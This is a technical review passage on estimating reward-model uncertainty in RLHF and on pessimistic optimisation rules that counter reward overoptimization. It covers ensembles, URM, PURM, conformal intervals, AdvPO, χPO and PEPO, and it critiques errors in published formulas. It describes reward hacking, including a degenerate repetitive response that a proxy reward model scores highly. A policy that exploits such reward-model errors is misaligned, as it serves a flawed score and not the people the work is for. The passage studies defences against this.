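Yang and colleagues extend the Laplace approximation from the last layer to all the LoRA weights. They replace z with the gradient of the score, which lists how much the score would change with each weight. For a linear head the gradient is z itself, so the formula for u is the same. They can add this to a trained reward model without retraining it. One of their examples is the kind of response that should get a high uncertainty. It decays into repetitions of "quality and quality and ensure", and the proxy gave it 7.1 while the gold model gave it −0.9.

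They also combine the method with an ensemble, by averaging the members' scores and giving the average a variance of

(variance of member 1 + … + variance of member n) / n²

This calculation leaves out disagreement between the models. If each of the five models in the opening example had a variance of 1, the combined variance would be 0.2 for both A and B, even though the models agree about A but not about B.

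### Networks that predict their own spread

A network can also output a spread directly. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) introduces URM, which outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each of several qualities, such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. It learns from numerical ratings instead of comparisons. The total reward is a weighted sum over the qualities, and the sum of the variances is meant to capture aleatoric uncertainty.

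Whether it does so depends on the loss. For a rating R, the usual loss for a normal distribution is, apart from a constant,

log s + (R − μ)² / (2s²)

which is lowest when s matches the typical distance between ratings and predictions. Lou and colleagues also tried a second loss, which draws a random score r from the predicted distribution and charges (r − R)². Averaged over the draws, that charge equals (μ − R)² + s². It always falls as s gets smaller, however much people's ratings vary, so training pushes the predicted spread towards zero. The second loss nevertheless gave the more accurate reward model, with 92.9 on RewardBench against 91.7 for the first and 92.0 for an otherwise identical model with no spread at all. Better accuracy is therefore no evidence that the predicted uncertainty is right.

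To capture epistemic uncertainty as well, Lou and colleagues trained an ensemble of three URMs with different seeds. One of their measures is the largest gap between any two members' scores, which would be 0.4 for A and 3.5 for B with the five models above. Another is the largest variance that any member predicts, which they describe as covering both kinds of uncertainty. That measure can miss disagreement, though, because two members can predict scores of 0 and 10, each with a small variance.

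*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trains a similar network, PURM, on ordinary comparisons. PURM averages the Bradley-Terry probability over the two predicted reward distributions. If the means differ by 2 and there is no spread, it predicts an 88% chance that the response with the higher mean is preferred. If the gap has a standard deviation of 2, the chance falls to about 77%. Training can therefore make a wrong prediction less confident by widening the spread, and a right one more confident by narrowing it. But a gap of 1.23 with no spread also gives 77%, so a single pair of responses cannot show whether the rewards are uncertain or just closer together.

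The standard Bradley-Terry model assumes that each response has one fixed reward and that all the randomness lies in the person's choice, so any uncertainty about the reward is epistemic. *RewardUQ* points out that URM and PURM change this assumption by treating the reward itself as random, which allows for aleatoric uncertainty in the score.

Sun and colleagues argue that a standard deviation is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart the means are. As their measure of uncertainty they use the average overlap between a response's distribution and those of many other responses. For two normal distributions with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the overlap is

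√(2s₁s₂ / (s₁² + s₂²)) · exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(s₁² + s₂²)))

The uncertainty is 1 when the two distributions are identical and approaches 0 as they separate. This makes it harder to prevent overoptimization, because an implausibly high score is treated as almost certain. Suppose typical responses have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A new response with the same distribution gets the maximum uncertainty of 1, while one with a mean of 6 and the same standard deviation gets only 0.01. A wider spread can also lower the uncertainty. A response with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10 gets 0.44. During training, Sun and colleagues compare each response with the policy's most recent ones, which limits the problem with high scores when the policy's scores all rise together.

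Tests of PURM's uncertainty estimate are suggestive but leave room for other explanations. As the share of reversed training labels grew, PURM's uncertainty rose until half were reversed and then fell, as aleatoric uncertainty should. The spread of a five-model ensemble did not follow this pattern, but that spread measures epistemic uncertainty, which need not follow it. PURM's uncertainty was also higher on mathematical, legal, Chinese and Japanese text than on ordinary chat, while the ensemble's was about the same everywhere. However, the figure for each dataset was the average overlap among its responses' reward distributions, so responses of similar quality would produce high uncertainty even if the model scored them perfectly. As a plain reward model, PURM scored 84.2% on RewardBench, close to the ensemble's 84.8%, with about a fifth of the compute.

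### Quantiles and conformal intervals

Ratings often lack the symmetry of a normal distribution. *Quantile regression* avoids assuming this symmetry by predicting several points of the distribution, such as the 10th percentile, the median and the 90th percentile. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* introduced this technique to reward models. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined it with a method of checking the resulting intervals against data, and called the result UARM.

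The network learns each quantile by minimizing a loss in which the weights on low and high predictions depend on the quantile. For the 90% quantile, a prediction 1 point too low adds 0.9 to the loss, and one 1 point too high adds 0.1. The total loss is lowest when a tenth of the ratings lie above the prediction. The median serves as the reward, and the distance between a low and a high quantile measures how much ratings of similar responses vary.

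The predicted quantiles may be wrong, so Pan and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training data to adjust them, using a technique called conformal prediction. The quantiles divide the range of ratings into slices with equal predicted probability. For each held-out response, they count how many adjacent slices it takes to reach the actual rating, always starting with the narrowest block. They then sort the counts and, with 999 held-out responses and a target of 90%, take the 900th smallest. Each new response gets an interval of that many slices.

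The guarantee holds if the new response comes from the same source as the 999. Its count is then equally likely to fall at any of the 1,000 places in the order, so it is among the lowest 900 at least 90% of the time. The network does not need to be accurate for this to hold, but an inaccurate network produces wide intervals.

But the 90% is an average over all responses. The intervals could contain the rating every time for four-fifths of responses and only half the time for the rest. Pan and colleagues prove that coverage approaches 90% for nearly every individual response as the data grow, but only if the predicted quantiles become correct. The adjustment is also a single number for the whole dataset, so it cannot widen the interval for just one strange response. Any extra width for that response has to come from the network's predictions.

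They tested whether the intervals pick out reliable scores, by having each method choose the half of the test responses it was most certain about. The table gives the share of the variation in ratings (R²) that the predictions explained on that half:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
| Dropout | 0.369 | 0.607 | 0.863 |
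| Ensemble | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 |
| Best other method | 0.527 | 0.770 | 0.955 |
| UARM | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |

UARM performed best on all three datasets, by a small margin over the next-best method and a large one over dropout and ensembles. However, each method chose a different half, and the methods also differ in their predictions, so the figures do not isolate the quality of the uncertainty estimates. The experiments predict ratings but do not train a policy.

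### Calibration and the RewardUQ comparison

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. To measure it, researchers sort predictions into bins and compare each bin's average prediction with how often people made the predicted choice. If a reward model makes half its predictions with 80% confidence and is right on 70% of them, and makes the other half with 60% confidence and is right on 60%, its expected calibration error is the weighted average of 0.10 and 0, or 0.05.

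*RewardUQ* adds a second measure for the bounds on each probability, which counts only how far the observed frequency falls outside them. If the upper bounds in a bin average 85% and people make the choice 90% of the time, the error is 0.05. If the upper bounds average 95%, the error is zero. A model can easily get a perfect score on either measure. Bounds of 0% and 100% are never wrong, and a model that always predicts 50% has no calibration error because the evaluation includes every pair in both orders.

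The researchers therefore also count how often a ranking is both confident and correct. Let T and F be the numbers of correct and incorrect rankings, and CT and CF the numbers of each that are confident, meaning that the two intervals do not overlap. The ranking score is

CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T)

Suppose a model ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly and is confident in 40 of its correct rankings and 4 of its 20 wrong ones. It scores 40/84 − 4/36, or 0.37. A model with the same accuracy but no uncertainty estimate is treated as confident in every ranking, so it scores 80/84 − 20/36, or 0.40. The score gives so much weight to accuracy that it can place a model with no uncertainty estimate above one with an informative estimate. The researchers acknowledge that the score involves trade-offs. When choosing settings, they first required a calibration error of at most 0.05 for predictions and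 0.01 for bounds.

They compared four methods: the 20 heads, the LoRA ensemble, dropout with DPO and the Bayesian linear head. The base models were Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen 3, with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, and Skywork-Reward-V2, versions of Qwen 3 with up to 8 billion parameters that had already been trained as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. They ran the LoRA ensemble and dropout only on models with up to 4 billion parameters because of the computation these methods require. They trained each method separately on three datasets, with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and tested all of them on RewardBench.

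The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the 20 heads scored higher when the training data came from UltraFeedback, the smallest dataset. The choice of starting network mattered more than the choice of method. The Bayesian head and the 20 heads, which both leave the large network frozen, did much better on the Skywork models than on the general-purpose ones. On the general-purpose models, they scored lower than the LoRA ensemble and dropout, which adjust the network itself and so depend less on how it represents text at the start.

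The researchers conclude that most earlier work, which started from general-purpose models, could have done better by starting from a reward model. This is sound advice for anyone who wants accurate and confident rankings, but the finding is less informative about uncertainty itself, because the Skywork models had been trained on 26 million additional comparisons. A frozen network also keeps any mistakes it learned from those comparisons, and the spread in predictions from new heads on top of it may not reveal them.

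Larger models brought diminishing returns. Their accuracy generally rose or levelled off, but they still assigned high confidence to too many of their mistakes. Calibration error was broadly similar across methods, mostly below 0.10 for predictions and 0.04 for bounds. The main exception was the set of 20 heads on the 32-billion-parameter model, where the error in the bounds rose sharply.

The width of the intervals depends partly on the choice of β. *RewardUQ* sets β to 2 for the 20 heads and dropout, but to 0.5 for the Bayesian head. If the Bayesian head's normal distribution were correct, an interval of half a standard deviation on either side would contain the true reward only 38% of the time. The label "confident" is therefore used here to compare models and does not correspond to a fixed probability of being right.

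*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) attributes some poor calibration to labels that record which response a person preferred but not how strongly. It recommends asking people how confident they are in each choice and training on the squared error between the predicted probabilities and the ones people state. Much of the benefit should come from the richer labels, since the usual logarithmic loss is also lowest on average when the predicted probabilities are correct.

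*RewardUQ* does not optimise policies against its reward models, so that the estimates can be studied separately from the effects of that further training. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, a survey of uncertainty in language models by Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), treats this as a general gap, because benchmarks mostly test whether an estimate is accurate, not whether acting on it improves the outcome. The survey also reports that, on reasoning tasks, confidence scores that are well calibrated across many questions can still be poor at separating right from wrong answers to the same question. This matters for reward models because best-of-n and reinforcement learning both choose among responses to one prompt.

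### When the policy changes the inputs

A benchmark measures calibration on a fixed set of responses, but optimising a policy selects for responses with high scores, which can worsen calibration even when every response is of a familiar kind. In Gao and colleagues' simple case, the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise. If both have a standard deviation of 1, an interval of 2 points either side of the score contains the true quality for 95% of random responses. For the highest-scoring of 64 responses, the noise raises the score by about 1.7 points on average, so the same interval contains the true quality only about two-thirds of the time.

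Conformal intervals lose their guarantee for the same reason, because the selected response no longer comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones. According to a bound in *C-GRPO* (2026), coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. For best-of-n, if no two responses tie, this distance is exactly 0.47 for n = 4, 0.78 for n = 16 and 0.92 for n = 64, so a 90% guarantee drops to 43%, 12% and zero respectively. Actual coverage can be much higher than the bound, as *C-GRPO* found when it calibrated intervals on school mathematics and applied them to graduate-level science questions. But that experiment changed only the questions and did not involve a search for responses on which the intervals fail.

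Statisticians can correct for some changes in the inputs by giving more weight to the held-out examples that have become more likely under the new distribution. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains that policy optimization is harder to correct for because the policy changes in response to a reward learned from the earlier data. The new inputs therefore depend on those data, which the standard correction does not allow for. Extended corrections do, but they need the probability of each output under both distributions, which is usually impossible to compute for long sequences. Language models are an exception because they generate text one token at a time and assign a probability to each token. However, a trained policy may favour responses that the reference policy would almost never write, which leaves few or no held-out examples on which to base the correction.

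During reinforcement learning, the reward model also has to score text unlike its training data. Matrix-based estimates handle this best, because their uncertainty grows as an embedding moves in directions that the training comparisons did not cover. They still depend on the network giving unfamiliar text an embedding that differs from those it gave the training text. A network that predicts its own variance or quantiles has no such mechanism, so on unfamiliar text its predicted spread is as unreliable as its score.

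Training that penalises uncertainty also favours responses whose uncertainty is underestimated, just as it favours responses whose reward is overestimated. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that UARM's intervals may become unreliable if the policy's output changes severely, and propose recalibrating the intervals during training. Recalibration would require new ratings of the policy's current responses.

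## Rules for optimising an uncertain reward

PPO and best-of-n both need a single reward for each response, so a developer who has several plausible scores needs a rule to reduce them to one. Most proposed rules are pessimistic: they lower a response's reward according to how uncertain that reward is. They differ in how much they lower it, and in whether they apply to each response separately or to the policy's output as a whole.

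### Combining the scores of an ensemble

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) sets out three rules for combining the scores: take their mean, their minimum, or their mean minus λ times their variance. A similar rule subtracts c times the standard deviation from the mean, which gives the lower end of an interval like those in the previous section. The table applies all four rules to the earlier responses A and B. Five reward models scored A between 1.8 and 2.2, and scored B 0.5, 2.0, 2.5, 3.0 and 4.0.

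| Rule | A | B | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.00 | 2.40 | B |
| Minimum | 1.80 | 0.50 | A |
| Mean minus standard deviation (c = 1) | 1.84 | 1.11 | A |
| Mean minus λ times variance (λ = 0.5) | 1.99 | 1.56 | A |

The variance penalty starts to favour A over B when λ exceeds about 0.24, and the standard-deviation penalty does so when c exceeds about 0.35. The variance here is computed by dividing by one less than the number of models. Coste and colleagues divide by the number of models, which would raise the first threshold to 0.30. If the reference policy writes A and B equally often and the KL coefficient is 1, the optimal policy writes B 60% of the time when the reward is the ensemble's mean and 21% of the time when it is the minimum.

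The mean gives little protection against a single faulty model. If one model in five overrates a response by 10 points, the mean rises by 2. The minimum has no setting to tune, and it does not overrate a response as long as at least one model does not. But the minimum tends to fall as the ensemble grows. When scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten is 1.54 below.

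The two penalties scale differently with the rewards. Doubling every score doubles the standard deviation but quadruples the variance, so a developer has to halve λ to keep the same ranking but can leave c unchanged. As with people's ratings, both penalties can also lower a reward when one score rises. If the fifth model raised its score for B from 4 to 5, the variance rule with λ = 0.5 would cut B's reward from 1.56 to 1.26. For an ensemble this is partly intended, because an exploited reward model would produce one very high score among moderate ones, but the rule makes the same deduction when the high score is right.

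### One formula for several rules

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives most of these rules from a single formula. Let p be the distribution of plausible rewards for a response, for example five scores with equal weight. An imaginary adversary may replace p with another distribution Q in order to make the average reward as low as possible, but pays β times the KL divergence of Q from p. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

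r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) } = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

To see why the two sides are equal, let Q* be the distribution proportional to p · exp(−r/β). Writing out the logarithms shows that the total for any Q is

β · KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

The first term is never negative and is zero when Q = Q*, and the second term does not depend on Q. So the adversary does best by choosing Q*, which leaves only the second term.

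With β = 1, the adversary puts 68% of the weight for B on the model that scored it 0.5. B's average reward falls to 1.12, and the KL penalty adds 0.60, giving an effective reward of 1.72. A's scores are close together, so reweighting them barely changes the average, and its effective reward is 1.99. A has the higher effective reward as long as β is below about 1.7. Zou and colleagues' rule for people's ratings has the same form, with β inverted and raters in place of reward models.

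Expanding the formula in powers of 1/β gives

r̃ = mean − variance/(2β) + (third central moment)/(6β²) − …

When β is very large, only the mean remains. When β approaches zero, KL divergence is barely penalised and the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score, which gives the minimum. For a normal distribution, the series stops after the variance, so the variance penalty is exact with λ = 1/(2β). The standard-deviation penalty comes from a slightly different game, in which KL divergence is capped at κ instead of penalised. For a normal distribution, the adversary can then lower the mean by √(2κ) standard deviations, so c = 1 corresponds to κ = 0.5.

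For other distributions, stopping at the variance can go badly wrong:

| β | A | B | B, stopping at the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 2.00 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 1.99 | 1.72 | 1.73 |
| 0.1 | 1.92 | 0.66 | −4.30 |
| Approaching 0 | 1.80 | 0.50 | Falls without limit |

At β = 0.1 the shortened formula gives B a reward of −4.30, although no model scored it below 0.5. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* points out this flaw but still recommends the shortened formula for small ensembles, because five or ten scores give poor estimates of the higher moments. The variance estimate is also poor, with a relative error of about 71% for five models. The full formula, by contrast, gives a reward that is too high on average when applied to a small sample, because the result can never be lower than the lowest score in the sample.

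The paper also proposes using the KL coefficient of the RLHF objective as the β in this formula, which would leave no extra setting to tune. It acknowledges that this is a simplification, because the KL coefficient controls how far the policy may move, while β controls distrust of the reward model. The simplification matters at realistic settings. A KL coefficient of 0.05, which some of the language-model experiments use, implies λ = 10 and would lower B's reward by about 17 points.

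A Bayesian derivation leads to the mirror image of the formula. Suppose that a response with reward r succeeds with probability exp(r/β), after a shift that makes the highest possible reward zero. Averaging this probability over p, and treating the reference policy as the prior in Bayes' rule, gives an effective reward of

β log E_p[exp(r/β)]

Uncertainty now raises the reward. At β = 1, A gets 2.01 and B gets 2.95, because the exponential gives more weight to the chance that B deserves a 4 than to the chance that it deserves 0.5. This optimistic version would push a policy towards the responses on which the ensemble's scores disagree most, which makes sense only if someone then checks those responses.

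Maximising expected reward does not justify either version of pessimism. The RLHF objective is linear in the reward, so averaging it over p is the same as replacing the reward with its mean. A risk-neutral developer who trusted p completely would therefore choose B. Pessimism needs another justification, such as risk aversion or a suspicion that p is wrong about the responses that optimisation finds.

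### Making uncertain changes cost more

Banerjee and Gopalan leave the rewards alone and change the constraint on the policy. For a given prompt, they require

Σ σ²(y) · (π(y) − π₀(y))² ≤ ε

where the sum runs over responses and σ²(y) is the variance of the estimated reward, which they take from ten output heads. Changing the probability of an uncertain response uses up more of the allowance ε. The effect differs from that of a penalty on the reward. A penalty pushes an uncertain response below its reference probability, whereas this constraint tends to hold it where it was.

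Their main theorem compares the resulting policy with one trained under the same constraint without the weights. It states that the weighted policy is no more likely than the unweighted one to have a lower true reward than the reference policy. The theorem assumes that the estimated reward R(y) equals the true reward r(y) plus a normally distributed error with mean zero and known variance, and that errors for different responses are independent.

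The proof starts from the direction in which each policy moves. Maximising the estimated reward under the unweighted constraint changes each probability in proportion to R(y), and under the weighted constraint in proportion to R(y)/σ²(y). The true gain is therefore a positive multiple of Σ R·r for the unweighted policy and of Σ R·r/σ² for the weighted one. Both sums are normally distributed, so the chance that each is negative depends only on its mean divided by its standard deviation:

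P(unweighted policy is worse) = Φ(−Σr² / √(Σσ²r²))

P(weighted policy is worse) = Φ(−√(Σ r²/σ²))

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

(Σr²)² = (Σ (σr) · (r/σ))² ≤ (Σσ²r²) · (Σ r²/σ²)

Dividing by Σσ²r² and taking square roots shows that Σr²/√(Σσ²r²) is at most √(Σ r²/σ²). Since Φ is increasing, the weighted policy has the smaller chance of being worse.

The published proof leaves out the requirement that probabilities sum to one. If every R(y) is positive, its solution raises the probability of every response, which is impossible. Adding the requirement repairs the argument. The unweighted policy then moves in proportion to the estimated rewards minus their plain average. Let c be the true reward minus its plain average, and let m be the average of the true rewards weighted by 1/σ². The two chances become Φ(−Σc²/√(Σσ²c²)) and Φ(−√(Σ(r − m)²/σ²)). Because the values of c sum to zero, Σc²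 equals Σc(r − m), and the same inequality gives the same conclusion. This holds when ε is small enough that no probability becomes negative.

In an example with three responses, the true rewards are 1, 0 and −1, and the errors have variances of 1, 1 and 10. The unweighted policy has a 27% chance of being worse than the reference policy, while the weighted policy has a 20% chance. With only two responses, the weights make no difference because the policy can only change by moving probability from one response to the other.

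None of these expressions depends on the size of ε, so a small step and a large step in the same direction are equally likely to be harmful. The theorem can therefore help with choosing a direction but not with deciding when to stop. Its assumptions also exclude the most damaging errors. If every reward model overrates long answers, for example, the errors have a positive average and are correlated across responses, which violates two of the assumptions.

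### Two errors in the published formulas

For training language models, Banerjee and Gopalan replace the squared differences with a weighted KL term, E_π[σ² log(π/π₀)]. They state that the best policy is then proportional to

π₀(y) · exp(R(y) / (βσ²(y)))

This is wrong whenever the variances differ. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero, with a multiplier μ to make the probabilities sum to one, gives

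π(y) = π₀(y) · exp((R(y) − μ) / (βσ²(y)) − 1)

If all variances are equal, the factor containing μ is the same for every response and cancels when the probabilities are normalised. Otherwise, it changes the responses' probabilities by different amounts and cannot be dropped.

Suppose the reference policy writes two responses equally often, with equal estimated rewards but variances of 1 and 10. The correct formula gives the more certain response a probability of about 79%, whatever the shared reward is. With β = 1, the printed formula gives it 50% if the shared reward is 0, 86% if it is 2, and 14% if it is −2. Since comparisons do not determine the zero point of a reward, the printed formula makes the policy depend on an arbitrary constant. The paper compares R/σ² to the Sharpe ratio from finance, but the Sharpe ratio divides by the standard deviation and has a natural zero because it measures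 returns above a risk-free rate.

Surprisingly, two equally rewarded responses do not keep their reference probabilities in the correct answer, because the weighted term is not a true measure of distance. At (0.79, 0.21) it equals −1.46, so it rewards the policy for leaving the reference policy. Adding σ²(π₀ − π) for each response would turn the term into a penalty that is zero only at the reference policy.

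Standard PPO code happens to avoid this problem because it treats the logarithm as a fixed part of each response's reward when it computes an update. These updates settle where R − βσ² log(π/π₀) is the same for every response, so equally rewarded responses stay at their reference probabilities. In their experiments, Banerjee and Gopalan weight the logarithm by σ instead of σ², so the theorem, the printed formula and the training run correspond to three different methods.

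The second error is in a theorem about subtracting β standard deviations from a policy's estimated gain. According to the theorem, the best penalised estimate does not exceed the best true gain with probability at least 1 − exp(−N/β²), where N is the number of prompt-response pairs. A larger β lowers the estimate, so this should become more likely to hold. But with N = 100, the stated minimum probability falls from 63% at β = 10 to 22% at β = 20.

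The proof's steps give 1 − exp(−β²/N), with the fraction inverted, which rises from 63% to 98%. Even so, the guarantee has little practical use. For a million prompt-response pairs, 95% confidence would require a β of about 1,700, a penalty so heavy that the best choice might well be to leave the policy unchanged.

### The worst case over a set of reward functions

The penalties on single responses are based on a separate worst case for each response. An alternative is to evaluate the policy as a whole under the single reward function that is worst for it, among all those that fit the comparisons reasonably well. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) analysed this approach in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* for rewards of the form θᵀz, a weighted sum of the entries of a fixed embedding z.

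They first find the weights θ̂ that fit the comparisons best. They then form a confidence set, which contains every θ with

√((θ − θ̂)ᵀ S (θ − θ̂)) ≤ f

The matrix S adds up the differences between the two embeddings in each comparison, much like H in the Bayesian linear head, so the set is narrow in directions that the comparisons covered and wide in the others. The radius f shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n), for d weights and n comparisons, and in the theory it is large enough that the true weights lie inside the set with high probability. Training then maximises the policy's average reward under the worst weights in the set.

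That worst case has an exact expression. If g is the policy's average embedding minus a fixed reference vector v, it is

gᵀθ̂ − f · √(gᵀS⁻¹g)

This rule again subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty from the estimate, but applies to the policy's average response. Subtracting v removes uncertainty about features that all the responses share, as taking the difference between two embeddings did for the Bayesian linear head, without changing how policies rank by estimated reward. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common embedding in the data as v.

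The guarantee follows in three steps. Let J(π) be a policy's true average reward, and L(π) its worst case over the set, both measured relative to v. If the set contains the true weights, L(π) is never above J(π). The chosen policy π̂ has the highest L, so L(π̂) is at least L(π*) for any other policy π*. Therefore

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) − L(π̂) ≤ J(π*) − L(π*)

and the last difference is at most 2f times the uncertainty about π*. The loss compared with a good policy thus depends on how well the data cover that policy's responses. How badly the reward model misjudges everything else drops out.

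Ordinary training lacks this protection. Suppose there are thousands of comparisons between A and B, but a third response C, whose true reward is 2 points below A's, appears in only one comparison, against A. C has a 12% chance of winning. If it wins, the best-fitting reward for C is as high as the model allows, and a policy that maximises the estimated reward chooses C. More comparisons between A and B would not correct the error. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which the uncorrected method loses at least 0.1 of reward on average, however large the number of comparisons, n, while the pessimistic method's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. They also prove that, apart from constant factors, no method can improve on the pessimistic one across all problems with good coverage.

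The theory assumes an embedding fixed in advance, but real reward models learn theirs. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) notes that researchers do not consider such methods scalable to language models, because they involve computing a confidence set and then optimising for the worst case within it.

### AdvPO

Adversarial policy optimization (AdvPO), which Zhang, Ton and colleagues introduced alongside their uncertainty estimate, is an attempt to make the approach practical. It allows only the last layer's weights to vary and solves

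max over π, min over θ of { E_π[θᵀz] − E_ref[θᵀz] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) }

with θ restricted to an ellipsoid of radius b around the trained weights. The second average is over reference responses, such as answers that people preferred in the data, and does the same job as v. The inner minimum has the same closed form as before, so training can proceed by ordinary gradient steps. With M for the matrix built from the training embeddings, and g for the difference between the average embeddings of the policy's responses and of the reference responses, a response with embedding z gets the reward

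θ̂ᵀz − b · zᵀM⁻¹g / √(gᵀM⁻¹g)

The deduction depends on whether the response pushes the policy's average further in an uncertain direction. Suppose M has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, b is 1, and the policy's average has moved by g = (0, 1). A response with embedding (0, 2) loses 2 points, one with (2, 0) loses nothing, and one with (0, −2) gains 2 points because it pulls the average back.

Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO's penalty is never more pessimistic than deducting each response's own uncertainty, because the length of an average vector is at most the average of the vectors' lengths. If half of a policy's responses differ from the references by (0, 2) and half by (0, −2), each has an uncertainty of 2, but the average difference is zero and so is AdvPO's penalty. An error in the second weight would make one half look better than it is and the other half look worse by the same amount.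 These errors cancel in the average reward, but individual users could still receive bad answers.

Two features of AdvPO weaken its link to the theory. The chosen level of confidence should determine the radius b, but Zhang and colleagues try four values of b² (1, 5, 10 and 15) and keep the one that stabilises uncertainty late in training and gives the highest reward on validation prompts. That reward comes from the same reward model whose reliability is in doubt. Zhang and colleagues also argue that reference responses steer training in a good direction if their true reward is positive on average, but comparisons only determine differences in reward, so the zero point is arbitrary and the condition has no fixed meaning.

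In a related method, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) penalise responses whose representations in the reward model lie far from those of the language model's responses before reinforcement learning. They prove in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* that this penalty is equivalent to a pessimistic objective in the reward model's representation space.

### What coverage guarantees

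Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure coverage without embeddings, by how much more often a policy writes a response than the data do:

C(π) = E_π[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here π₀ is both the reference policy and the source of the responses that people compared. Its own coefficient is 1. A policy that always gives the same answer has a coefficient of 10 if π₀ gives that answer 10% of the time, and a million if π₀ gives it once in a million times. The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the coefficient.

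Methods without pessimism depend on the largest coefficient among all policies the training might produce, because any badly covered response could have an inflated reward. Pessimistic methods can depend on just the coefficient of the policy they are compared with. This condition, called single-policy coverage, requires the data to contain good answers but not every kind of bad one. Training then does nearly as well as the best policy that the data cover adequately, and never much worse than the reference policy, whose coefficient is 1.

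The guarantee depends on which responses the data contains. If the best answer to a question rarely appears among the compared responses, its coefficient is huge and the guarantee is almost meaningless for that answer. A pessimistic policy will then tend to prefer a mediocre answer that appears more often. Zhu and colleagues define coverage less strictly, so that a new response counts as covered if its embedding differs from v only in directions that the comparisons explored. Neither kind of coverage helps when the labels on the covered responses are wrong.

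Zhu and colleagues suggested that the usual KL penalty may be a practical form of pessimism, because it keeps the policy near text that the data cover. Huang and colleagues argue that this penalty is too weak. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio π/π₀, whereas C averages the ratio itself. If a policy switches entirely to an answer that π₀ writes once in a million times, the KL divergence is only 13.8. At β = 0.1, overrating that answer by 1.4 points would be enough to outweigh the penalty.

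### Pessimistic direct preference optimization

The χ² divergence is a measure of difference between two distributions that equals C(π) − 1, so a penalty on it charges for poor coverage directly. Huang and colleagues use it to modify DPO, which has no separate reward model from which to subtract anything. In ordinary DPO the implicit reward is β log z, where z is the ratio π/π₀, plus a constant for each prompt. If the penalty is the KL divergence plus half the χ² divergence, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

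r = β(z + log z) + a constant for each prompt

The χPO method replaces β log z in the DPO loss with this expression, which takes about one line of code. Because of the extra z, a large increase in probability requires a much higher reward. When (r − constant)/β is 10, DPO multiplies a response's probability by about 22,000 and χPO by about 8.

Huang et al. prove a guarantee for χPO that requires only single-policy coverage and holds for general policy classes. They conclude that overoptimization comes partly from the algorithms, not just from a shortage of data. The proof assumes the Bradley-Terry model. They also prove that no method can have such a guarantee for preferences that need not come from a reward, such as the cycles described earlier.

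Another pessimistic variant adds a term to the DPO loss that raises the probability of responses from the reference policy. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, so training can reduce the probability of both while the gap widens, and the added term resists this. The existing guarantees for this variant require the set of possible policies to be convex, meaning that any mixture of two policies is also in the set. Neural networks of a fixed size don't meet this condition, and Huang and colleagues show that the guarantee fails without it.

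χPO also has an assumption that practice often violates, namely that the reference policy wrote the responses in the data. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, contains answers from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities are not public. In February 2026, Barla, Nevali and colleagues, in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, proposed a method that does not need those probabilities.

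Their method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into separate parts and trains one DPO policy on each. Every policy defines an implicit reward, β log(π₁/π₀) for the first, β log(π₂/π₀) for the second, and so on. PEPO applies the minimum rule to these rewards. Substituting the minimum into the exact solution of the RLHF objective cancels π₀ and leaves a simple result:

π(y | x) is proportional to the minimum over members of πᵢ(y | x)

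apart from a correction for each member's free constant on that prompt. Suppose two members give three responses probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). The minima are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, which rescale to 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125, so the response on which the members agree gains.

Computing the rescaling is infeasible for real text, but sampling from the combined policy doesn't require it. The sampler draws a response from one member and accepts it with a probability equal to the minimum probability across members divided by that member's probability. In the example, this takes 1.25 draws on average, which is one divided by the sum of the minima. It takes many more when the members disagree, and Barla and colleagues suggest that a model could answer "I do not know" if sampling takes too long.

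The theory adds a small shift to the DPO loss to make each member cautious. In effect, it pretends that the winning response lost two more comparisons. A response that won 9 times out of 10 gets the reward gap for 9 wins out of 12, which is 1.10 instead of 2.20. With enough members, PEPO's loss compared with any policy π* is then at most about

√(C(π*) · e^R · X · Y² / N)

apart from logarithmic factors. N is the number of comparisons, R the range of the rewards, X the number of prompts and Y the number of possible responses to each. The exponential term arises because comparisons between very unequal responses nearly always have the same winner, so they carry little information about how large the gap is.

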